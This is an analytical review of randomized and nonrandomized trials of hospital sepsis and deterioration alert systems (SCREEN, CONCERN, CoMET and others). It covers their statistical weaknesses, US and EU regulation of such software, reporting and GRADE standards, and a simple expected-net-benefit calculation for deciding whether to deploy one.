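In this design, wards contribute more patients without alerts early in the trial and more patients with alerts late in it, so the effect of the alerts is mixed up with anything else that changes over time. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. It has two groups of wards, each with 1,000 patients in each of three periods. The risk of death without alerts rises from 4 to 5 to 6 percent over those periods, perhaps because of an epidemic, and live alerts always prevent one death in five.

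| | Wards that switch early | Wards that switch late |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 40 deaths, no alerts | 40 deaths, no alerts |
| Period 2 | 40 deaths, live alerts | 50 deaths, no alerts |
| Period 3 | 48 deaths, live alerts | 48 deaths, live alerts |

In total, 136 of 3,000 patients with live alerts died, against 130 of 3,000 without them, so the alerts seem slightly harmful even though they prevented a fifth of deaths. Comparing the wards within period 2 gives the right answer, 40 deaths with alerts and 50 without, because both groups of wards faced the same epidemic. Adjusting for time means relying on comparisons like this one.

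In SCREEN, too, mortality was lower with live alerts only after adjustment. Critical Care Reviews, which summarizes trials for clinicians, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2 percent) died in hospital within 90 days on wards with live alerts, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1 percent) on wards without them. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93).

The physician Adam Cifu criticized this result in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*. He called the benefit "minuscule", cited a crude difference of 0.1 percentage points, and calculated that a hospital would have to screen 1,000 patients to prevent one death. But crude mortality was slightly higher with the alerts, so the crude difference can't be used to calculate deaths prevented. Readers of Sensible Medicine made a better objection, that the crude comparison is wrong for a stepped-wedge trial because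 it ignores time. The trial's adjusted result corresponds to one death prevented for every 206 patients admitted (140 to 425), with or without sepsis, which would be a very large benefit for a pop-up message.

The adjusted risk ratio of 0.85 is reliable only if the adjustment was adequate. It implies that about 3.7 percent of the patients with live alerts would have died without them, compared with the 3.1 percent who died on the wards with silent alerts. For that to be true, the patients with live alerts must have been at considerably higher risk to begin with, and there is good evidence that they were. On admission, 11.8 percent of them were diagnosed with COVID-19, against 5.2 percent of the patients with silent alerts, and 22.7 percent had weakened immune systems, against 15.8 percent. If 10 percent of patients with COVID-19 and 2.8 percent of everyone else died, the additional COVID-19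 cases alone would raise the expected death rate by about half a percentage point, which is most of the gap.

Arabi and colleagues planned a statistical model with terms for the hospital and for whether the ward was reserved for COVID-19 patients at the time. The model would treat wards and periods as random effects, which pull each estimate toward an average. Analysts of stepped-wedge trials more often give each calendar period its own fixed term, which removes any change that all the wards share. Random effects may leave part of such a change in the estimate. Without results from both models, nobody can tell whether using random effects made the alerts look more or less effective.

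What staff did differently does not easily explain the size of the benefit. In the hospitals' earlier data, patients who met the alert criteria accounted for just under half of all deaths. To reduce all deaths by 15 percent, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly a third of the deaths in that group. Yet among patients who set off an alert, the share who received intravenous fluids within 12 hours rose only from 6.8 to 14.4 percent, and the share who had a lactate test rose from 10.3 to 14.2 percent. During their time on the ward, 80.8 percent received new antibiotics, compared with 72.2 percent of those whose alerts were silent. One of the readers who defended the adjusted figure also pointed out that outcomes seemed to improve in patients who never set off an alert. Wards received training before their alerts went live, which could explain that improvement, but so could a trend that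 the statistical model did not fully remove.

Cifu also objected that the researchers counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. Patients on wards with live alerts had slightly shorter stays, so a few more of their deaths could have happened after discharge, though probably not enough to explain a 15 percent reduction.

The trial also found possible harms. After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20 percent higher with live alerts (11 to 31 percent), those of a *C. difficile* infection were 30 percent higher, and those of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24 percent higher. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired multidrug-resistant bacteria. The dialysis result amounts to about 200 additional patients, compared with roughly 140 to 165 deaths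 prevented. Some patients saved by the alerts may have lived long enough to need dialysis, but even if all of them did, that would not account for the whole increase. Incomplete adjustment for COVID-19, which can damage the kidneys, is another possible explanation. A hospital cannot reasonably accept the adjusted result for deaths and dismiss the one for dialysis, since both come from the same patients and much the same method.

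SCREEN will dominate future meta-analyses. In a simple pooling with the seven earlier trials, it would get about 93 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate would be close to 0.85 with a narrow confidence interval. That estimate would mostly reflect SCREEN's result, with the same uncertainty about time, even though it would look like agreement among eight trials.

### CONCERN: which deaths count

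CONCERN is a machine-learning model that infers how worried nurses are about a patient from what they enter in the record. It can use, for example, entries showing that a nurse checked vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires every six, or held back a scheduled heart drug because the pulse seemed low. Every hour it rates each patient green, yellow or red, and the color appears in the patient list without interrupting anyone. CONCERN is designed to use clinicians' suspicions, which Epic's first sepsis model may have picked up by accident, so that physicians can see what nurses have noticed.

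Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the colors or not. Each unit kept its assignment for a year, so CONCERN avoids SCREEN's problem with time. The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. At any given point in their stay, patients on units that showed the colors died at a 36 percent lower rate than patients on the other units (hazard ratio 0.64, 0.53 to 0.78). Their rate of unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25 percent higher (9 to 43 percent).

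The researchers' analysis stopped at the first event in each stay, which matters because these results would otherwise be extraordinary for a colored icon with no required response. The deaths they report are those in which patients "experienced in-hospital mortality as the first negative event". The published counts confirm this, because the five outcomes add up exactly to the number of stays in each group.

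| First event | CONCERN visible | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Discharged alive | 30,754 | 25,521 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 |
| Unplanned intensive-care transfer | 505 | 377 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 |
| Death | 181 | 265 |
| Total | 33,024 | 27,869 |

Suppose a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse overnight and dies there in the morning. This counts as a death. If a red icon instead prompts staff to move the patient to intensive care at midnight, and the patient dies there two days later, it counts as a transfer. The reported number of deaths falls even though the patient dies in both cases. Statisticians call transfers and deaths competing events here because the analysis counts only whichever comes first.

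By a rough estimate from the published adjusted ratios, the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer first-event deaths than expected and about 100 more first-event transfers. The extra transfers could explain the whole reduction in deaths only if nearly all of those patients later died, which is implausible. If three in ten died, the transfers would account for about 30% of the reduction.

A larger uncertainty is that the trial did not count deaths that followed sepsis, a cardiac arrest or a transfer. More than 2,000 patients in each group had one of these events, and they are the patients most likely to die. If 15 percent of them died in both groups, total mortality would be 1.5 percent with CONCERN and 2.1 percent without it, a reduction of 28 percent. If 20 percent of them died in the CONCERN group and 15 percent in the other, the reduction would be about 12 percent. A count of all deaths in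 hospital, including those after one of these events, would make these assumptions unnecessary.

The final article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 and seems to use the same count. NEJM Clinician gives the article's death rates as 0.55 and 0.95 percent, which match 181 of 33,024 and 265 of 27,869. It also reports one death prevented for every 250 patients, which has the same weakness.

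The exclusions may have introduced another bias, which randomization would not prevent because the alert itself may influence who is excluded. The researchers left out patients who received hospice, palliative or comfort care, or a do-not-resuscitate order, before any of the outcomes occurred. This is reasonable for patients who arrive with such an order, but a red icon might lead a physician to discuss a patient's wishes with the family sooner. If the patient then chose comfort care and died, the death would not be counted in the CONCERN group, whereas a similar patient on a usual-care unit might die before anyone had that conversation and be counted.

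Patients also moved between units with and without the display. The original protocol included an analysis by unit, but the researchers dropped it because so many patients changed units (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, supplement to the final article). They instead assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only 9. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, which should correct for most of this imbalance.

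A real benefit is still quite possible. Nurses often notice trouble before vital signs change, and earlier intensive care might save some patients. The nonrandomized study at Mount Sinai also found more escalations of care and fewer deaths with live alerts. But the size of the benefit is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

Other descriptions of the trial left out these doubts. "It works, and saves lives," wrote Liu in a summary for physicians, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quoted the lead researcher as saying that the technology ensures "more lives saved". These claims have a far better basis than similar claims about TREWS, because CONCERN had a randomized comparison group. The trial also reported an 11.2 percent shorter stay, a figure that has been repeated but is wrong. The trial's own averages (157.9 and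 172.7 hours) and its adjusted ratio of 0.914 both give 8.6 percent.

### Displays that did not change care

A third large trial found no benefit. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested CoMET on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. CoMET uses continuous heart and breathing data to display how each patient's risk is changing. The researchers randomly assigned which beds had the display, and the trial covered 10,422 hospital visits. Staff received training but were not required to respond in any particular way.

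The rate of deaths, emergency transfers, emergency intubations, cardiac arrests and emergency operations did not differ between the groups. Among patients who had one of these events, it came later for those with the display, but chance could explain the difference. The model did identify sicker patients, since those whose scores spiked stayed in hospital twice as long as the others (6.8 days versus 3.4).

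The trial may have missed a benefit because staff moved 11 percent of the patients into or out of beds with the display, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues stopped counting those patients when they moved. Staff tended to move the sicker ones to beds with the display. If 10 of 100 patients in ordinary beds are about to deteriorate and nurses move 5 of them to beds with the display, the analysis drops those 5 from the ordinary group without adding them to the display group. The ordinary group then looks healthier than it was, which would hide a benefit. The moves also suggest that staff found the display useful, or at least reassuring, but that is not evidence that it helped patients.

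Neither CONCERN nor CoMET required staff to respond to its display, so a required response cannot explain why CONCERN reported a large benefit and CoMET reported none. The results may differ because CONCERN covered many kinds of ward, while CoMET covered only one, where patients already had continuous heart monitoring. The difference could also come from how each trial counted patients who moved during their stay.

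In another recent trial, the failure came at an earlier step, because physicians rarely acted on the score. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a test of RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score for emergency patients. Its AUROC was 0.84, better than the standard scores in the trial and at least as good as clinicians' intuition. But physicians changed their treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups. With so few changes in care, even a larger trial could not have found a benefit to patients.

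REVEAL-HF, a heart failure trial, had a similar result. Physicians at four Yale-affiliated centers received an alert with the patient's estimated risk of death, and neither their decisions nor the patients' outcomes changed. The principal investigator, Tariq Ahmad, said this calls into question whether "accurate prognostic information alone" improves decisions, according to The Hospitalist. He also acknowledged that many clinicians may have ignored the alerts. In either case, a good prediction did not help because the physicians already knew how ill their patients were or did not know what to do differently.

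### An alert that may have harmed and one that may have helped

Trials of alerts for other conditions have had mixed results. In a trial published in the *BMJ* in 2021, Wilson and colleagues tested pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group and 20.9 percent in the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, started dialysis or died.

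At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of the others. These hospitals treated only 765 patients in the trial, and surprising subgroup results are often due to chance. The researchers also could not identify what the alerts might have led staff to do wrong. Still, nobody had expected an alert about a blood test to be dangerous, and without a randomized comparison group there would have been no reason to suspect that it might be.

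The most encouraging result comes from a trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan, which Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. The trial tested software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns physicians about hospital patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients died in the alert group and 4.3 percent in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99).

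The reduction amounts to about one death from any cause prevented for every 140 patients. It was larger among patients whose recordings the software rated as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69; 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the warnings caused it. But the main confidence interval almost reaches 1, so the true benefit could be very small, and the trial took place in only one country's hospitals. The trial supports the idea that an AI alert can save lives by finding danger that physicians have overlooked, but it is not evidence about sepsis alerts, which often concern patients whom staff are already treating.

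### Faster treatment and survival

Because mortality trials need so many patients, researchers often measure how quickly staff act instead. Nonrandomized studies of emergency-department alerts report large improvements on such surrogate outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reports a pooled estimate that patients were 52 percent more likely to receive antibiotics within the time limit when a hospital used alerts. But the studies measured the delay from different starting points, including arrival, triage, the first vital signs and the alert itself, so the pooled figure does not describe any one delay.

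In the randomized trials, the effect on antibiotic timing almost disappears. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues had timing data from four trials, in which patients received antibiotics an average of about five minutes (0.08 hours) sooner with alerts. The confidence interval runs from 26 minutes sooner to 17 minutes later.

This is also a reason to doubt the 16 percent reduction in the odds of death in the same review. Even on the generous assumption that each hour of delay raises the risk of death by a tenth, saving five minutes would reduce a 15 percent risk only to about 14.9 percent, and saving 26 minutes would reduce it to 14.4 percent. If the alerts saved as many lives as in the central estimate, they must have done so mostly in some other way, such as through closer monitoring or better-chosen treatment, but chance is a simpler explanation.

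The one randomized trial in the emergency-department review found that alerts meaningfully shortened the time to antibiotics. Tarabichi and colleagues tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at MetroHealth, with alerts that went to pharmacists as well as physicians. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. These results are better than version 1's poor accuracy elsewhere would suggest, but the trial's 598 patients were far too few to measure an effect on deaths.

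A 2026 trial tested a surrogate outcome more directly. At UC San Diego's two emergency departments, researchers used a large language model to give attending physicians near-real-time feedback on whether their care met the sepsis quality measure that US hospitals report to Medicare. The feedback raised compliance with the measure, but mortality did not change. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but Rhee and colleagues had already found that the link between this measure and survival disappeared once they adjusted for how complicated the patients' illnesses were.

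## What regulators, journals and hospitals require

A company can sell an early-warning model without running a trial like SCREEN or CONCERN. Regulators, journals and hospitals rarely require proof that patients do better with the software than without it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union ask mainly for evidence of accuracy, and journals ask researchers to describe their studies fully. Hospitals largely decide for themselves how much to test.

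### Which tools count as medical devices

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions for exclusion:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information about the patient.
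3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

Sepsis alarms fail the last two of the four conditions. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), say that software is a device if it detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. A program that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails all four conditions, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. The test doesn't depend on machine learning, so SCREEN's simple alert, which fired on two of three warning signs, would also be a device in the United States.

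The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the fourth condition because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. A clinician in a hurry has little time to check the software's reasoning. Studies of sepsis alerts have more often found staff ignoring them than relying on them too heavily, but the FDA's definition of automation bias also covers failing to act because no prompt appeared. Some clinicians worried that their colleagues might make this mistake and stop watching patients the software had not flagged.

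The 2026 guidance loosened one rule. The FDA no longer enforces device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could benefit a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble. The FDA would still oversee the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, so the change does little for early-warning models.

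Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) described a "significant shift" in the FDA's approach, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift. For sepsis alarms, Covington's reading is better. Sheppard Mullin was also considering the FDA's January 7 withdrawal of its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's existing policies.

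A tool can meet the definition of a device without having FDA clearance. Bayesian Health (2026) describes its sepsis software, which the FDA cleared in April, as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive 510(k) clearance. If that is right, hundreds of hospitals were already using version 2 of Epic's model without 510(k) clearance. FDA guidance documents describe the agency's current thinking and do not themselves create enforceable duties.

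### What FDA clearance shows

The FDA set its evidence requirements for sepsis software in April 2024, when it authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore. Nothing similar was on the market, so the product went through the De Novo route, which creates a new class of device and rules for it. The order (FDA, 2024) requires a maker to test its software on representative patients whose data were not used to develop it. The maker must justify how it decided who had sepsis, report measures such as sensitivity and PPV, and break the results down by site and demographic group. It must also show that clinicians can use the software correctly, and plan to monitor its performance after launch.

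A model that works only at the hospital where its maker built it should have trouble meeting these rules. The order also addresses the danger that a wrong risk category could lead to unnecessary or delayed treatment. It does so through accuracy testing, labeling and monitoring, and does not require a comparison of patients treated with and without the software. Makers must report adverse events from their clinical tests, but a test on past records cannot show whether alerts cause harm, because nobody saw the alerts during treatment.

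Through the 510(k) route, a manufacturer need only show that a later product is equivalent to an earlier one. The first sepsis device did not have to improve survival, so later ones can be cleared without improving survival or adding any evidence on outcomes.

It can be hard to judge even whether the two products are equally accurate, because ImmunoScore is only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. In Bayesian Health's test, about 3 percent of all encounters involved sepsis, and 19 percent of flagged encounters were true cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 20 percent had sepsis, about 65 percent of flagged encounters would be true cases. According to the FDA summary, the agency took the difference in populations into account when it compared the two products.

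Company officials went beyond this evidence when they told CIDRAP that theirs was the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA's summary gives the timing of flags relative to the onset of sepsis, not to the first sign that a clinician was concerned. The software's 115 inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, any of which can reflect a clinician's suspicion. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, said in a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive that earlier deployments had "proved it works at the bedside", but the clearance process did not test that claim.

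### Medicare's extra payment for new technology

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, comes closer to requiring proof of benefit. It normally pays hospitals a fixed amount for each type of inpatient stay, but for a few years it can also pay up to 65 percent of the cost of a new technology. To qualify by the usual route, the technology must offer a "substantial clinical improvement" over existing care.

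In fiscal year 2021, Medicare opened an alternative route for products with the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation. These products needed FDA marketing authorization and had to pass a cost test, but their makers did not have to show substantial clinical improvement. The FDA can grant the designation early in development if there is a reasonable expectation that a device could treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively.

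Bayesian Health's software has this designation. Under the alternative route, a sepsis alert could therefore qualify for extra payment based on its promise, accuracy and cost, so the payment is not evidence that Medicare has found a benefit. Early payment might help hospitals adopt a valuable tool sooner, but it also gives the maker less reason to pay for a large trial.

### Federal transparency rules

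Many hospitals use the early-warning model that comes with their electronic health record. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for these record systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). People often call this information a "model card".

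HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the model card's contents, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and a description of its training and test data. Developers also had to cite any evaluations of whether the tool had reduced deaths, illness or length of stay. This was the only item that dealt directly with benefit, but developers with no such evaluation could state that the information was unavailable. They could do the same for external validation. Hospitals could at least learn from the card that the evidence was missing.

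ONC has now abolished the model-card requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing them along with 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, as summarized in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the agency scaled back its plans before issuing the final rule on October 26, 2026. The final rule removed only 14 criteria, but it still eliminated the model-card requirements, as Pennic (2026) noted in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

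Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so in early December the change was final but not yet in force.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the removals as a way to cut developers' costs and give hospitals more choice. The proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the model cards, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That complaint is reasonable if the cards were meant for busy nurses, who may never have opened them, but less convincing if they were meant for hospital committees choosing a model or researchers trying to find out how a developer had tested one. The certification program never required the models to demonstrate clinical utility.

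The change matters most for models without FDA clearance that are built into health records. The label of cleared sepsis software must still describe the software's development data, validation results and known limits. For an uncleared model, a hospital will have to request this information from the vendor, preferably before signing a contract.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires clinical evidence of a device's safety, performance and benefit. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all these classes, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before its maker can sell it.

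This standard is formally stricter than substantial equivalence, but the regulation defines clinical benefit broadly. The definition includes a positive effect on how clinicians manage patients and, for diagnostic tools, outcomes related to diagnosis. A manufacturer can also use existing studies and, under certain conditions, data on an equivalent device. A sepsis model can therefore meet the standard without a randomized trial of its effect on mortality.

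The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment, transparency and human oversight. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for testing medical AI before launch, describes the Act as treating AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk. The original deadline for AI in medical devices was August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The Act also covers risk management, data quality and accuracy, but it does not require the makers of early-warning models to show that patients do better.

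### What journals ask authors to report

Researchers have written separate reporting guidelines for each stage in the testing of medical AI, and many journals ask authors to follow them.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or validation of a prediction model | Where the data came from, how the outcome was defined, accuracy and its uncertainty |
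| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early evaluation in live care | How clinicians used the advice, changes to the system during the study, errors and harms |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trial | Software version, how its output entered into decisions, analysis of its errors |

The guidelines roughly follow the stages of evaluation, from measuring a model's accuracy to measuring its effect on patient outcomes. DECIDE-AI is especially useful for early-warning models because it draws attention to what staff do with an alert, which AUROC does not measure. But Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that none of these guidelines sets a numerical standard that a system must reach before researchers test it on patients. A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still report an AUROC of 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

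Good reporting can show readers that a comparison is weak, but it doesn't strengthen the comparison. For example, CONCERN's published counts show that its result left out deaths after a transfer to intensive care, but not how many patients in each group died in total.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE to judge how far they can trust a reported benefit. It rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, and a very low rating means it is probably substantially different. The international sepsis guideline uses GRADE, and it rates its evidence on antibiotic timing as very low.

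Under GRADE, evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of high certainty, and evidence from nonrandomized studies usually starts at low. A panel then looks for five kinds of weakness. The table shows how these apply to SCREEN's finding of 15 percent fewer deaths, treated as if it were the only evidence available. The ratings involve judgment, and another panel might rate the evidence differently.

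| Possible weakness | What SCREEN offers | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The benefit appears only after adjustment, and more patients with live alerts had COVID-19 | Down one level |
| Inconsistent results | There is only one trial to consider | None |
| Indirect evidence | The alert used a simple rule in Saudi hospitals during the pandemic | None for similar alerts and hospitals; down one level for a machine-learning model elsewhere |
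| Imprecision | The confidence interval, 0.77 to 0.93, excludes no effect | None |
| Publication bias | The researchers published their analysis plan before the results | None |

The rating would be moderate certainty for a similar alert in similar hospitals and low certainty for a machine-learning model in the United States. It depends on the question as well as the study, so a vendor cannot assume that SCREEN's rating applies to a different product.

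GRADE also allows panels to raise the rating of nonrandomized evidence, for example when an effect is so large that confounding is unlikely to explain it. A common rule of thumb is a risk ratio below 0.5 or above 2. Kaiser's risk ratio of 0.84 is far from either threshold, so the result would stay at low certainty or below despite the study's good design. Some methodologists would start with a higher rating and then lower it for confounding, but the final rating is usually similar.

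### Claims of value in 177 studies

Journals have had less success in ensuring that authors' conclusions match their evidence. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, examined 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and laboratory results. Of these, 81 came from an earlier systematic review and 96 from a random sample of papers published in 2025 and 2026, so the percentages for recent papers are estimates.

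Among the older studies, 84.0 percent claimed value beyond prediction, as did an estimated 87.7 percent of the recent ones. Most of these claims were cautious, for example that a model might support clinical decisions. But 3.7 percent of the older studies and an estimated 13.7 percent of the recent ones said the model would improve care or outcomes. None of the 177 studies had evaluated its model prospectively, even by running it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions.

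Studies that met more of Feng's evidence criteria were not detectably more likely to claim value beyond prediction (odds ratio per criterion 1.17; 95 percent confidence interval, 0.80 to 1.70). Researchers had confirmed the combined model's advantage on patients from another site or setting in 28.4 percent of older studies and an estimated 20.9 percent of recent ones.

The strongest claims were more common in studies with certain kinds of evidence. An estimated 24.0 percent of studies that had tested the advantage externally claimed improved care, compared with 8.7 percent of the others. The gap was wider (32.2 versus 6.5 percent) for decision-curve analysis, which uses past records to calculate whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm at a given threshold. Some authors seem to have treated a better test of a model's predictions as evidence that care had improved.

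A model's apparent advantage also depended on what researchers compared it with. Suppose a scan alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, laboratory results alone give 0.80, and the two together give 0.83. The combined model gains 0.13 over the scan but only 0.03 over the laboratory results, and a paper that omits the second comparison makes the scan look far more valuable. In 78 studies that tested every data source separately, the average gain was 0.046. Leaving out the best single source would have raised it to 0.108. The same problem arises when researchers compare an early-warning model with nothing instead of with a score that a nurse can add up by hand.

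The review is a limited guide to sepsis alerts, because most of the models used medical images and cancer was the most common specialty. It also included only studies that compared a combined model with a simpler one. Researchers usually make this comparison during development, so the review may have missed models whose prospective trials were published separately. Its finding about what authors claim before such trials exist is still persuasive.

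### Testing a purchased model

Hospitals can test whether a model is accurate for their own patients, but many do not. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test thoroughly, because a hospital could answer yes after a quick check of just one of its many models.

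Local testing matters partly because hospitals differ in how they work, as well as in which patients they treat. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models using only administrative data and care-team activity came close to the accuracy of models that used the full record, including vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes. A model that relies on care-team activity may do worse at a hospital where staff order tests later or for different reasons. Yang and colleagues want hospitals to ask before deployment whether the information that makes a model accurate will exist when staff most need help.

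Retraining a model on local data can recover some of the performance it loses at a new site. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well in development but had an AUROC of only 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it on local data raised the AUROC to 0.75.

Small hospitals have trouble measuring a model's sensitivity precisely because they see few sepsis cases. If a hospital has 50 cases during a silent trial and the model catches 30, the model's measured sensitivity is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent. The hospital could not tell a rather poor model from a fairly good one. It would need to test for longer or pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

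### Why monitoring gets harder after launch

Once staff act on the alerts, even a large hospital has trouble measuring the model's accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 24 of the 40 who would develop sepsis, along with 96 others. Suppose the hospital switches on the alerts, and early treatment prevents organ failure in 6 of the 24. Those six no longer meet the definition of sepsis, so the hospital counts them as false alarms. The model then appears to be getting worse because the treatment worked, with measured sensitivity falling from 60 to 53 percent and PPV from 20 to 15 percent.

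Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose instead that they prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 6 flagged patients whose abnormal blood results have another cause. These patients may now meet the definition of sepsis, which would raise measured sensitivity to 65 percent and PPV to 25 percent. If both effects occur, the errors cancel out and the hospital measures the same accuracy as before the launch.

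Retraining on these data could harm patients, because the updated model would learn that patients like the six whom early treatment saved do not develop sepsis. It would give similar patients lower scores, staff would stop receiving alerts about them, and some would again be treated too late. The FDA requires makers of sepsis software to monitor its performance and look for the causes of any change, but a drop in accuracy alone does not show whether a model is failing or succeeding. The FDA record for Bayesian Health's device lists no authorized plan for future changes. Such a plan would have let the company make specified updates without a new application.

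A hospital can partly avoid this problem by continuing to withhold some alerts at random to see how similar patients fare without them. This gives the clearest answer, but if the alerts work, some patients miss the benefit. A less intrusive option is to repeat Stanford's comparison of patients just above and just below the alert threshold, since those below it receive no alerts anyway. But with only a few hundred patients near the threshold, a hospital might need several years of data to detect a change in deaths.

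## Weighing uncertain benefits in decisions about deployment

Hospitals usually have to decide whether to use an early-warning model before anyone knows whether it saves lives. If they wait for better evidence, patients may die because of the delay. Hospitals can compare these options by estimating the expected net benefit, which is the average result over all the ways a launch could turn out, weighted by likelihood.

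### Expected net benefit

In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected net benefit = N × d × p × q − H − C

N is the number of patients affected, and d is the best available estimate of the number of deaths the system prevents per patient. p is the chance that the effect is real rather than the result of a flaw in the comparison, and q is the chance that a real effect carries over to the new hospital. H is the expected number of deaths the system causes, for instance through false alarms. C is the number of deaths that the money and staff time spent on the system could have prevented elsewhere.

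Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis, 150 of whom would die without alerts. The two pooled estimates discussed earlier, one from nearly all nonrandomized studies and one from randomized trials, imply the following.

| Evidence | Ratio for death | Deaths prevented per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all nonrandomized | Risk ratio 0.81 | 29 | 14 to 44 prevented |
| Randomized trials | Odds ratio 0.84 | 21 | 54 prevented to 22 additional deaths |

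The second row takes an extra step because it starts from odds. Without alerts, the odds of death are 150/850, or 0.176. Multiplying by 0.84 gives 0.148, which corresponds to 129 deaths.

Suppose the hospital's managers start from the first row. They think there is a 50 percent chance that the comparison is sound and a 60 percent chance that a real effect would carry over to their wards. The model in the earlier example set off 96 false alarms for every 40 patients with sepsis, which would mean 2,400 here, and the managers guess that one in 1,200 leads to a death. They also think the money would save three lives if they spent it on more nurses. The expected net benefit is then

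28.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 2 − 3 ≈ 3.6 deaths prevented.

If the managers put the chance of a sound comparison at 25 percent, the result is −0.7, and they should hire the nurses. The published confidence interval is the same in both cases, because it does not account for bias.

A launch is worthwhile when p × q exceeds (H + C) / (N × d), which is 5/28.5, or 18 percent, in this example. The managers would need to be only 4 percent confident if the harms and costs came to one life, but 53 percent confident if they came to 15 lives, as they might for a program with many dedicated nurses.

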